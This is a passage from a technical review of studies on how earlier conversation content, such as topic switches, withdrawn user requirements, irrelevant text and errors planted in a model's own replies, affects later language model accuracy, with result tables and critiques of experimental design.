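Earlier tasks involving tweets and summaries hurt all four models. Film reviews, the most distant task in the ranking, did less harm than summaries in three of the four models and helped two. Gupta and colleagues found only a weak correlation between distance and harm, and none between harm and the average length of a turn in the earlier task.

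The algebra results are fragile. The test has 99 questions with four options each, and three of the models scored between 21% and 31% without any history, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Mistral's 22.6% loss is about five questions. In a separate table for the same history length, GPT-3.5 gained 6.5% after the tweet questions instead of losing 14.1%. Some losses are also due to formatting, because after a topic switch GPT-3.5 and Mistral more often gave multiple-choice answers that the grading program could not read.

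The film-review test, with about 1,070 reviews, is more reliable and shows much smaller effects. Llama's score fell by 5.3% after algebra, and no other switch lowered any model's score by more than 1.3%. Some switches raised scores considerably. For example, GPT-4's score on tweet questions rose by 25.6% after film reviews.

To check whether any unrelated text would do the same harm, the researchers gave the two open models a history of random exchanges that the models had generated themselves. Accuracy on film reviews did not change, but accuracy on algebra fell, most of all for Llama. The researchers conclude that the losses come mainly from the change of task rather than from unrelated text in general. The evidence for this is thin, because accuracy on film reviews hardly changed after task switches either, and the random history did affect accuracy on algebra.

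### Newer models and a different baseline

Those four models date from 2023 or earlier. Kawarada and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1-mini, Gemma-3n, Qwen3-VL and Pixtral, on three text tasks and three image tasks. They again used correct earlier answers, with histories of one, three or five examples, and drew five different samples for each length.

Their baseline is a history from the same task instead of no history, which controls for the presence of earlier turns. But examples of the same task often improve performance, and losing that improvement then counts as harm. In Gupta and colleagues' results for GPT-4 on tweet questions, the score was 25.6% higher after film reviews than with no history, and 35.8% higher after other tweet questions. Against the same-task baseline, the film reviews would appear to lower the score by 7.5%.

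The table gives Kawarada and colleagues' average changes after five examples, relative to the same-task baseline.

| Model | Text history, image question | Image history, text question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −35.5% | −4.5% |
| Gemma-3n | −42.7% | −7.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | −29.0% | −0.8% |
| Pixtral | −19.0% | −3.2% |

Switching from text to image and switching from image to text both count as a "different modality," yet the losses differ greatly. The distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

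Part of the large loss comes from the form of the answers. For one set of visual questions, GPT-4.1-mini's replies averaged 1.69 words after examples of the same task and 3.69 words after multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one case, "yes" became "Yes, the leaves are large", which counted as a failure. A mismatch in answer format significantly hurt GPT-4.1-mini after three or five examples, but not the other models. A mismatch in the reasoning required caused no significant loss in any model.

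These results suggest that changing the subject alone may do little harm if the type of task stays the same. MT-Random fits this account, since its unrelated programming requests changed the subject but not the type of task, and o4-mini did as well with them as without them.

### Four kinds of content at five lengths

*Is Length Really A Liability?* varies the content of the earlier turns as well as the conversation length, which it changes in five steps from 1 to 21 turns. Its 999 yes/no questions come from the BoolQ dataset, and the model may also answer "I don't know". With no earlier turns, the three small open models it tests answered 72% (Qwen2.5-7B), 61% (Phi-4-mini) and 14% (DeepSeek-LLM-7B) of the questions correctly.

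One question is whether ethanol takes more energy to make than it produces. The earlier turns before such a question come in four versions:

- Instructions ask the model to confirm how it will answer, for instance that it will not guess.
- Related turns ask about neighboring subjects, such as biofuels.
- Invented-term turns ask similar questions about made-up names.
- Misleading turns also use made-up names, but push the model toward the wrong answer. If the correct answer is yes, they ask for a note promising not to say "Yes" just to please the user.

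The study fits a regression to the results. In the table, a positive number means that correct answers became more common relative to incorrect ones as the conversation got longer.

| Earlier turns | Phi-4-mini | DeepSeek-LLM-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.043 | 0.115 | 0.085 |
| Related | 0.011 | 0.028 | −0.004 (not significant) |
| Invented terms | 0.022 | 0.023 | −0.002 (not significant) |
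| Misleading | 0.013 | 0.008 (not significant) | −0.015 |

Eight of the 12 effects are significantly positive, and only Qwen with misleading turns got significantly worse. If the regression counts length in turns, Qwen's coefficient of −0.015 means 20 more turns lower the odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one by about 26%. Qwen also said "I don't know" less often as misleading turns accumulated, so a user would have had less warning of its mistakes.

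The positive numbers don't always mean a larger share of correct answers. Phi-4-mini responded "I don't know" more often in longer conversations of every kind, which can reduce the number of wrong answers without increasing the number of correct ones.

The instruction turns are not a distant topic in the usual sense, although the study describes them as semantically unrelated to the question. A request to rely only on widely accepted facts could improve the answer directly, which may be why length helped most in the version with these turns. An explanation of biofuels is also probably longer than a confirmation, so the versions probably differ in token count even at the same turn. Turn count and token count still rise together in this design, but the results are evidence against the idea that increasing them always does harm, at least in short conversations with small models.

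### Errors near and far from the question

*KnowMT-Bench* compares related and unrelated content more directly. Chen, Huang and colleagues edited the turn before each of the 85 questions that GPT-4o had answered well, writing three versions: correct but unrelated, wrong and unrelated, and wrong and related. The factual score fell from each version to the next while contradictions of the reference answer rose, and related errors did by far the most damage.

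The researchers kept only questions with a factual score of at least 60% and no contradictions, so contradictions could only rise. This selection exaggerates the harm from all three versions, which makes their ordering more informative than the size of any one loss.

The design also lacks a fourth version, with a turn that is correct and related. Another of their experiments partly makes up for this. For 100 finance questions, the researchers replaced Qwen-2.5-7B's answers to all the earlier questions with correct, sourced answers they had written. The model then did better on the final question than with its own history or with no history. The model and the questions differ from those in the GPT-4o test, but together the results suggest that related content has a stronger influence, helping when it is right and hurting when it is wrong.

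### When the user changes the request

A requirement that the user has dropped is still very closely related to the question, but it is now wrong. Tack and colleagues build conversations that contain such requirements by working backward from an existing benchmark problem. Earlier turns introduce different values or a preceding task, and the final turn completes the original problem, so the benchmark's own grader can score the last answer.

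In the main test, each conversation contains two reveals, two revisions and two switches. GPT 5.5's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school arithmetic and from 80% to 71% on database queries. The researchers also tested four models on arithmetic while varying the number of reveals, revisions and switches separately, and accuracy fell as any of the three increased. Adding changes also adds turns, tokens and replies, so these results do not isolate the harm done by outdated values.

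In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of outdated information from those of length. Their benchmark, IntentFlux, turns existing tasks into conversations in which the user adds, deletes and replaces requirements. The user gives some alternative values and later replaces them, and also gives "decoys", which are constraints the user later withdraws. The researchers keep a decoy only if obeying it would change the grader's verdict.

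They ran 627 tasks at three levels of difficulty with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Level | Replaced values per task | Withdrawn constraints per task | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.476 |
| Medium | 1.71 | 1.67 | 0.419 |
| Hard | 2.24 | 2.50 | 0.384 |

The average number of turns also rose, from 13.2 at the easy level to 37.1 at the hard one. The effect varied by task. The score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell from 0.582 to 0.273, but the score on tool calls rose from 0.657 to 0.705.

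To test the effect of length, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-122B all the final requirements in the first turn, followed by messages confirming that nothing had changed. They compared this with a version in which the requirements changed over the same number of turns, with user messages of similar length. On 125 tasks, the model scored 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 with the confirmations and 0.469 with the changing requirements. The extra turns therefore account for about 14% of the loss. In arithmetic, however, the confirmations alone lowered the score from 0.952 to 0.667, the same score as with the changing requirements.

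The other 86% includes more than the effect of outdated information. In the control, the model has every requirement from the start, while in the other version it learns some of them late, and the sharded conversations showed that gradual disclosure alone can lower scores. The model's own replies also differ, because it may have already worked on a version of the task that the user then changed.

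### Telling the model what still holds

If the model's only problem were working out which requirements still apply, giving it the correct list should fix that. Zhang, Cao and colleagues inserted the true final requirements just before the user's last message and left the rest of the conversation in place. They compared this with StateForge, a system in which another model keeps a running list of the current requirements.

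| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Changing requirements, no help | 0.367 |
| StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| True final requirements | 0.549 |
| Single message | 0.778 |

(The unaided score differs from the 0.469 in the length test, although the model and tasks are the same, so scores are comparable only within each experiment.)

Giving the model the true list of requirements recovers 44% of the gap. The remaining 56% is about the same share as remained in the RECAP tests on sharded conversations. Something in the earlier conversation still hurts performance after the model has the right requirements. The cause could be the outdated messages themselves or the replies in which the model acted on them, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

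Shortening the history did not reliably help. One system that summarized the conversation scored 0.354, and another that compacted it scored 0.392. A summary can keep both an old value and its replacement without making clear which one applies. But StateForge's advantage may not depend on its special list. In a separate comparison with the same number of model calls and the same token budget, an ordinary recap scored 0.441 and StateForge scored 0.428, a difference well within the margin of error.

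Restatement worked better in a test where Qwen3.5-122B used tools in simulated delivery, shop and travel services. The score was 0.697 with the final request alone, 0.594 after changes without a restatement and 0.720 when the user restated the request at the end. The share of tasks with full credit was 19% in all three conditions, so the scores differ only in partial credit. Even so, the harm that remains after a restatement evidently depends on the kind of task.

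### Does more distant material do more harm?

If distance caused the harm, random text should hurt more than text that resembles the question. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, compared the two on 11 datasets of questions, reasoning problems, behavioral tests and tool use. They added a random document, a random conversation from WildChat, or a model-written passage that resembled the question but didn't help answer it. The table shows results for four of the seven models.

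| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Random conversation | Look-alike passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |

All seven models did worst with the look-alikes. The averages are harmonic means, which give great weight to a model's lowest scores. The most dramatic result, an 80.6% loss for a small DeepSeek model, is largely due to one tool-use score that fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With ordinary averages, that loss is about 45%. Every model still does worst with the look-alikes on ordinary averages, although gpt-oss-120b scores only about one point lower with them than with random conversations.

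Random conversations also lowered the averages by 16% to 29%, so irrelevant history is not always safe, even for reasoning models. Look-alikes were not the most harmful on every dataset. On competition mathematics, gpt-oss-120b scored 93.0 with nothing added, 90.0 with a look-alike and 85.4 after a random conversation.

The comparison is also biased toward the conclusion that related text is worse than unrelated text. Lee and colleagues removed any added text that helped with the problem, which is a sensible precaution, but related text is more likely to help. The related text that remained could only be useless or misleading. Competing filler and the rejected proposals in Intent-Eval have the same limitation, because the related text in those tests was also wrong or no longer valid.

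Sorting the results by correctness as well as distance gives a clearer picture.

| | Correct or harmless | Wrong, competing or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Related to the question | Often helps, as with examples of the same task or corrected histories | Causes the largest losses |
| Unrelated to the question | Ranges from no effect in MT-Random to clear losses from random conversations | Does less harm than related errors in *KnowMT-Bench* |

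Wrong content does not seem to do more harm the further it is from the topic of the question. A wrong statement can rarely replace a fact the model needs unless it is about the matter in question. *MUDDLE* (2026), a benchmark that tests questions about documents with topical and random distractors separately, even cites earlier work in which some off-topic documents improved the answers.

The question is still open for correct content. Examples of the same task help more than examples of another task, which fits the assumption, but same-task examples also show the answer format. In the closest thing to a direct test, Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare's plays with mathematical lemmas, and the scores hardly changed. However, that test used a single message, and the lemmas may have been too unrelated to the problem to help.

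### What a fair test needs

A fair test of topic distance would give every history the same number of tokens and turns. Gupta and colleagues fixed the number of turns but not tokens, and their average turn length ranged from 75 tokens for summaries to 143 for algebra. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) controls length better. It sorts distracting passages into easy, random and hard by their relevance to the question, and makes them all about 100 to 150 tokens long. But the passages are retrieved documents rather than conversation turns, and the hard ones are meant to mislead.

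The test also needs earlier conversations at several distances from the topic of the scored question, and the researchers should choose these before they see any scores. Suppose the scored question is which documents a driver needs to tax a vehicle in Northern Ireland. The earlier turns could concern vehicle tax in another country, income tax, employment law or cooking, with factual questions and answers of similar length throughout. A separate comparison could keep the subject fixed and change the type of task, for example from answering questions about vehicle tax to summarizing articles about it. If the subject and the type of task changed together, the effect of a new answer format could be mistaken for an effect of subject.

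Finally, the history must be correct at every topic distance, which is hardest to ensure for the nearest topics. A correct conversation about vehicle tax may give away part of the answer, and a correct one about another country's rules may suggest the wrong documents. *The First Drop of Ink* uses GPT-4o-mini to remove hard passages that contain the answer in any form, including a paraphrase. A test of distance would need that check and another for statements that a reader could mistake for a different answer.

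## Planting errors in the model's own earlier answers

Some experiments keep the topic fixed and vary whether the model's earlier answers are correct. The experimenter writes those answers, makes some of them wrong and leaves the rest of the conversation unchanged. Changing an old answer from 57 to 67 adds no turns and hardly affects the token count, so any change in the model's next answer must come from the content of the old one.

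*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used this design and found that models make more errors when their context contains errors attributed to them. The paper calls this effect self-conditioning.

### A running sum over many turns

In their task, the model receives a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole-number value from −99 to 99. In every turn, the user names one or more words, and the model adds their values to a running total that starts at zero. In the basic version, it must answer with only the new total. The prompt gives the values and the order of the steps, so the model doesn't need outside knowledge or a plan.

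Here are three turns with one word each. In the last column, the experimenter has planted an error in the second answer.

| Turn | Word and value | Total with a correct history | Total with a planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm, 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach, −31 | 57 | 67 (planted) |
| 3 | alone, 46 | 103 | 113 |

The true sum of the three values is 103 in both cases. But Sinha and colleagues measure turn accuracy, which depends only on whether the total changed by the right amount since the previous answer. Going from 67 to 113 adds 46, which is the right amount, so the answer counts as correct. An old mistake is therefore not counted again at every later turn.

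Taken literally, this rule also marks a model wrong for correcting an earlier error. A model that added up all three values again and wrote 103 would have changed the total by 36 instead of 46. This is unlikely to have affected the main results, because without written reasoning even the largest models tested could not reliably add the values of two words in one turn.

### What a constant error rate would produce

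Long tasks can fail often even if no step is harder than the first. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing *t* steps without an error is *p*ᵗ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the horizon, the number of steps at which success falls to that rate:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

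With *p* = 0.99 and *s* = 0.5, the horizon is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. It would be 14 steps at 95% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. This is why Sinha and colleagues argue that small gains on short tasks can hide large gains in the length of task a model can finish.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating this kind of calculation as a null model and blaming task length for failures only when results fall short of its prediction. An agent that makes 80% of individual code repairs correctly should complete four in a row about 41% of the time. Only a success rate well below that, such as 10%, would need a further explanation.

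Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, giving them one word per turn. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant error rate, this would require accuracy of about 95.5% or lower on every turn, including the first.

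Turn accuracy provides a more direct test. Compounding lowers the chance of a perfect run but not turn accuracy, which would stay at *p* if compounding were the only effect. In the experiment, turn accuracy fell as the conversation went on, so the later turns were harder for the models.

### Histories with a chosen share of errors

By turn 100, the context holds more tokens, more turns and more of the model's mistakes than at the start. To isolate the effect of the mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's answers with artificial ones in the same format and varied the share that were wrong. They then compared accuracy at turn 100.

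Accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial level even when every earlier answer was correct. Sinha and colleagues attribute this loss to the long context. Accuracy fell further as they increased the share of wrong answers in the history. The histories had the same number of turns and almost the same number of tokens, so neither turn count nor token count can explain the additional loss.

The cause of the first loss is less certain. Even with an error-free history, turn 100 follows 99 other turns, which add both tokens and replies. The totals also grow to several hundred, which may make the additions slightly harder. Padding the first turn until its context was as long as the one at turn 100 would have shown how much of the loss occurs without the extra turns.

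Sinha and colleagues plot the accuracies for each model size but do not list them. They report that larger models handled the long context better but were no less prone to self-conditioning, and in the caption to their results they describe the effect as increasing with size. Commercial-scale models without reasoning also showed self-conditioning. Part of the increase with size may occur because models that do well with a clean history have more accuracy to lose.

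The effect of planted errors also depends on how many errors a model would make on its own. As an invented example, suppose a model errs on 2% of turns when its history contains no errors, and each percentage point of errors in the history raises that rate by half a point. In a very long conversation, its error rate would settle at 4%, because 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. If each point added 0.9 points instead, the rate would settle at 20%. A history of only wrong answers is therefore an extreme condition for most models, and the harm from the first few errors is more relevant to ordinary use.

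Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct artificial errors in chains of reasoning. The models were significantly worse at correcting errors they had made themselves, even when the artificial errors covered the natural ones well.

ChainSWE, a benchmark that Peng and colleagues discuss, avoids this problem by using an agent's own mistakes. Agents fix a series of bugs in the same software project. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. Nearly half of the later failures (318 of 663) were on bugs that the same agents could fix from correct code. But broken code makes the next repair harder for anyone, so self-conditioning did not necessarily cause the drop.

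### Does it matter who made the error?

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from training models to predict the next token. A transcript full of wrong totals makes another wrong total a likely continuation. If so, errors made by someone else might do similar harm.

In *Pigeonholing* (2026), Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues either had the user suggest a wrong answer or put one in the model's earlier replies, then asked the model to solve the same problem. On spatial reasoning problems, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost an average of 39% of their accuracy when the error came from the user and 37% when it appeared in their own replies. The speaker mattered more on controversial claims, where the models reversed their usual position in 28% of responses after an opposing reply attributed to them and in 18% after the user took the opposing side.

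Repeating the error increased the harm. Three small open models lost 10% to 42% of their accuracy after one wrong reply and 24% to 62% after five. But each repetition also added a turn and more tokens, and Nam and colleagues did not compare these conversations with equally long ones containing harmless replies. Sinha and colleagues' comparison at a fixed turn avoids this problem.

The models often copied the planted answer. Each GPQA-Diamond question has three wrong options, so a model choosing evenly among them would match the planted one in about a third of its wrong answers. Across seven open models, 45% to 87% of wrong answers matched it after two planted replies, and 75% to 99% after ten. Copying cannot explain self-conditioning in the running-sum task in the same way, because the correct total changes at nearly every turn. A planted error can therefore lead a model to repeat a particular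 answer or make it less accurate on a new step.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, held the conversation even more constant. In one example, a user asks whether chess is a sport, the experimenter fixes the model's answer as "Yes" or "No", and the user then asks whether chess is mainly a hobby. The two versions differ by exactly one token. Armstrong calls the effect on the second answer coupling:

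κ = ℓ(second answer | first answer "Yes") − ℓ(second answer | first answer "No")

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the odds of answering "Yes" rather than "No". A positive value means that the first answer makes the model more likely to give the same answer the second time. Across 22 open models, Armstrong traced most of this influence to a single direction in each model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect.

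The influence sometimes worked against repeating the first answer. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, a fixed push along this direction had the opposite effect on more of the questions. In one Qwen3 model, changing only the opening instructions reversed how the model used the earlier answer. Many of Armstrong's questions concern opinions, so these results measure influence rather than error. They still show that one earlier token can change a later answer when token count, turn count and topic are fixed.

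### When reasoning removes the effect

Sinha and colleagues repeated their test on Qwen3 models with "thinking" enabled, which makes the models reason before answering. Accuracy at turn 100 then stayed stable no matter how many of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

The paper offers two explanations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may have made the models less likely to continue the pattern in the context. The interface also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped the models treat each new turn independently. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because both apply to the same models.

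Prompting Gemma3 models to reason did not remove the effect. When the history contained only final answers, these models copied that format and stopped reasoning, even when instructed to continue. The researchers therefore had to include earlier reasoning in the history and use a program to generate errors in it. This makes the comparison with Qwen3 uneven, because Gemma3's context contained flawed reasoning as well as wrong totals.

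Reasoning does not protect models on every task. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check these drafts, and had them solve the problem again. The table gives accuracy for four of the models on 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
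|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 41.4 |

GPT-5 lost little on this competition set and almost nothing on two of the three others. The open models still had substantial losses on most tasks, even when they were told in the prompt that the draft was wrong. Cheng and colleagues also compared the structure of solutions to a number puzzle. Attempts made with the wrong draft in the prompt resembled that draft more than attempts made without it did.

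Unlike the planted totals, these drafts are full solutions to the problem the model still has to solve, and they often came from other models. The problems are also much harder than a single addition. Cheng and colleagues selected problems that their reference models solved only some of the time, where a misleading draft is most likely to change the result. Given their findings, the claim that thinking fixes self-conditioning should be limited to tasks where the model can easily work out the next step afresh.

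Even an error in the model's current reasoning does not always make the final answer wrong. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests this by altering one step in a correct chain of reasoning and having the model continue from there. The model explicitly corrected the error in about 27% of cases and reached the right answer without doing so in another 45%. In the remaining 28%, its final answer was wrong.

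### Shorter histories and fewer turns

If old errors do harm, removing them from the context should help. Sinha and colleagues tried this with Gemma3-12B by keeping only the most recent turns (a sliding window). The model kept an accurate total for longer with smaller windows.

Limiting the model to a smaller window of recent turns works because the latest total contains everything it needs from the earlier ones, but this would fail on a task that required a fact from the start of the conversation. A smaller window removes tokens, turns and replies along with the errors, so the improvement does not show which of them mattered. Using the same windows on an error-free history would show how much of the benefit comes from removing errors.

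Asking the model to check its earlier total worked less well. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Sinha and colleagues also kept the total number of additions fixed and varied how many the user requested in each turn. No arrangement was best for both models they report. Qwen3-32B did worse with many simple turns, while Gemma3-12B did best with very few or very many turns and badly in between. A uniform penalty for each turn boundary would not by itself produce Gemma's pattern. But fewer turns mean more additions per turn, so this test changes the difficulty of each turn as well as the number of turns.

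Testing the parts of the task separately gives clearer evidence against a general effect of turns. Models remained nearly perfect over long conversations when they only had to look up a value or only had to add two given numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when they had to add a given number to a running total, and faster when they also had to look the number up. Turns and tokens accumulated in the easy versions too, with little loss of accuracy. However, those versions produced few errors that could affect later turns, so their stability is compatible with self-conditioning.

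### A ledger with separate scores

A single score for each turn can hide which part of a task is failing. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tests Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, on a 400-step ledger task whose parts can be scored separately. Each user message contains a record with a short code, two integers and a random string. The model replies with the number of records so far, the code in capital letters, the sum of the integers and a copy of the string. If the code has appeared before, it must mark the record as a duplicate instead. The model's actual replies stay in the context, including any mistakes.

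The counter was correct at all 8,000 steps of 20 runs, and again when the runs were repeated on a second machine. Errors in the code or the sum remained rare, with no clear increase. But the error rate for recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. This increase came from codes last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, which can appear only late in a run, and from new codes that the model marked as duplicates. The model did not miss repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier more often in the second half.

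This increase may not require self-conditioning. When Serval examined only the steps before the model's first error of any kind, duplicate recognition still got worse in the second half. That comparison includes only five late errors on each machine, so it is suggestive at most.

Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant prose and invented codes before each record. The block appeared only in the current message, not in the history. The counter now failed in 20 of 20 runs on each machine, while errors in the code and sum showed no clear change. At step 100, the block increased the median prompt from about 5,860 tokens to 6,668. The ordinary runs passed that length soon afterward without a counter error, so total token count cannot explain the failures. The counter failed in 20 of 20 runs even when the block was relevant and listed the codes already seen.

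To test how the model used its previous count, Serval planted an error in one of the model's replies at about step 100, without adding any blocks. If the correct count was 101, for example, the history contained 111. In all 20 runs, the model's count was still 10 too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. In a second set of 20 runs, every later message began with a reminder of the correct count, and the model returned to it within two steps every time.

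This persistence differs from self-conditioning. A model that continues with 112 and 113 keeps the original error but makes no new ones, because it adds one correctly each time. Every later step would therefore count as correct under Sinha and colleagues' turn accuracy. The task also requires the model to carry a count forward, so relying on the last value is reasonable.

Another experiment tested whether reminders could prevent errors when the irrelevant block appeared before every message. Each condition had 20 runs of 200 steps.

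| Added to the irrelevant block | Runs with a counter error | Replies with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Correct count before every message | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Neutral text of the same length | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Correct count once, after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |

The neutral text rules out added length as the reason the reminder worked, though the reminder's wording may have helped along with the number it gave. A single reminder was less dependable. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight returned to the correct count for at least five steps, but four of those later lost it again. The experimenter's program always had the correct count, so a real application would need its own reliable record to do the same.

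All the injection and reminder experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model on a single artificial task in French. The 20 runs show that the effects are reliable in this setting, but they cannot show how common the effects are in other models. The runs are still a counterexample to the idea that every part of a model's answer gets worse as turns and tokens accumulate. The 8-billion model's perfect count does not hold across the Qwen3 family. Without added blocks, the count went wrong in 14 of 20 runs with the 4-billion-parameter model, in none with the 14-billion model and in two with the 32-billion model.

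## Removing or replacing the model's earlier replies

To estimate how much a model's ordinary replies harm its later answers, researchers take recorded conversations, remove or replace the model's replies, and have the model answer again. Experiments with planted errors don't measure this, because they show only that a wrong earlier answer can spoil the next one.

### Ways to edit one conversation

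In one of the sharded arithmetic problems that Huang and colleagues tested, the user wants to know how much John earns by cutting a tree into planks. The user's second message gives only the tree's height, 80 feet. Qwen3-4B assumed that the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated a volume of 44.2 cubic feet. It based every later step on that volume and ended with 81.5 planks and $97.80. Without its earlier replies in the context, it worked with lengths alone and got the correct answer, 80 planks and $96.

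The table shows what an experimenter could put in place of the reply about the volume. The summary is an invented example.

| Edit | In place of the reply | Turn count | Token count | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The volume calculation | Same | Same | Same |
| Deletion | Nothing | Lower | Lower | Gone |
| Placeholder | "[Response provided]" | Same | Lower | Gone |
| Summary | "The tree's volume is about 44.2 cubic feet." | Same | Lower | Partly kept |
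| Text of equal length | An encyclopedia passage, or a repeated placeholder | Same | About the same | Replaced |

Comparing the original conversation with the equal-length version comes closest to isolating the effect of content. Comparing the short placeholder with the equal-length version tests the effect of token count. Replacing replies with a summary has the least predictable effect, because the summary may keep the invented volume but drop the reasoning that would have exposed it.

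Deleting a reply removes a turn boundary, because it leaves two user messages next to each other, and moves all the later text to earlier positions. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, therefore adds a masked version, which hides the replies but keeps everything else in its original position. It reports that removing or masking the replies recovers part of the loss. Masking leaves a gap in the position numbers, which can also make models perform worse.

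### Real conversations with fewer replies

Huang and colleagues compared five contexts on 350 real conversations of five to ten turns, drawn from WildChat and from ShareLM, another collection of chats. They tested GPT-5.2 and three open models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. The contexts were:

- the full conversation
- all the user's messages, with a placeholder for each reply
- all the user's messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply
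- only the previous turn and the new message
- only the new message.

GPT-5 compared each answer with the one from the full conversation, judging overall quality and whether the answer stayed on topic. The table shows how many of the four models gave answers that were about as good as those from the full conversation, or better.

| Context | Quality | On topic |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 3 | 4 |
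| Previous turn only | 3 | 4 |
| Placeholders | 1 | 2 |
| New message only | 0 | 0 |

"About as good" is a lenient standard here because it includes cases where the full conversation won significantly more often, as long as the two confidence intervals were no more than 10 percentage points apart. The results therefore suggest that most of the text in old replies is dispensable, but removing it may still make responses somewhat worse.

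Summaries also made the new answers about 25% shorter at the median, and sometimes more relevant. In one conversation, the user asked for a function that splits text into segments, and three turns later asked for a different function to test another method. The model reused its old code and never wrote the second function when its full replies were in the context, but it did write it when they were replaced with one-sentence summaries.

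The placeholder results are harder to interpret for two reasons. The old replies in the main test came from the original chats, so the tested model had not written most of them. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own replies instead, two of the open models did better with placeholders than with the full conversation. The placeholder version also included an instruction to focus only on the user's most recent message, which could help with a fresh request but hurt when the user had spread the requirements over several messages.

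On 103 sharded arithmetic problems with answers a program could check, omitting the model's earlier replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. One problem asks how much tea there was at a party where four students drink 1.5 quarts each, 16 students drink 2 quarts each, and 10 quarts are left. GPT-5.2 gave a correct provisional answer after the user described the first four students. When the user added the other 16, GPT-5.2 recalculated without the first four and answered 10.5 gallons instead of 12. When a placeholder replaced the provisional answer, it counted both groups.

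The provisional answer contained no mistake, so earlier replies can do harm even without errors. The example also partly supports Liu and colleagues' account of misread intentions, since the model treated an addition as a correction. But the user's messages were the same in both versions, so the earlier reply must have encouraged the misreading, unless the difference was due to chance.

### Errors carried over from earlier replies

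Huang and colleagues call this kind of harm "context pollution", meaning that errors, fabrications or stylistic habits from earlier replies spread into later ones. To estimate how common it is, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 GPT-5.2 replies in 150 WildChat conversations. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%) in 59 conversations.

| Kind of carry-over | Replies |
|---|---|
| Following an earlier reply instead of the new instruction | 39 |
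| Reusing wrong or unsuitable code | 30 |
| Repeating an invented fact | 27 |
| Repeating a habit of reasoning or style | 6 |
| Misusing an earlier formula | 1 |

(The categories add up to 103, one fewer than the reported total.)

In one flagged conversation, the user asked about a US government program that paid people to trade in old cars. GPT-5.2 could not open the user's link, so it wrote a general answer that probably drew on a related paper by Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer. When the user later asked for a summary of the linked paper, the model attributed it to those three economists, although Mian and Sufi wrote it. When placeholders replaced its earlier replies, the model summarized the paper without naming any authors.

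The 14.3% depends on another model's judgment, and Huang and colleagues checked only some of the flagged replies by hand. GPT-5.2 might also have made some of the same mistakes in a new conversation, so the figure doesn't estimate how many answers would improve without the old replies.

To test whether the errors came from the earlier replies or just from the length of the context, they took the 96 cases in the three most common categories. They replaced every earlier reply with unrelated text of the same length, from Wikipedia or random Python files, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Claude Haiku 4.5 found no carry-over in any of the 96 new answers.

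Huang and colleagues conclude that the content of old replies causes these errors more than length does. That is reasonable for these particular errors, but the result was close to guaranteed because a model cannot carry over a false citation that is no longer in its context. The test could have failed only if GPT-5.2 had picked up something from the filler or the checker had raised false alarms.

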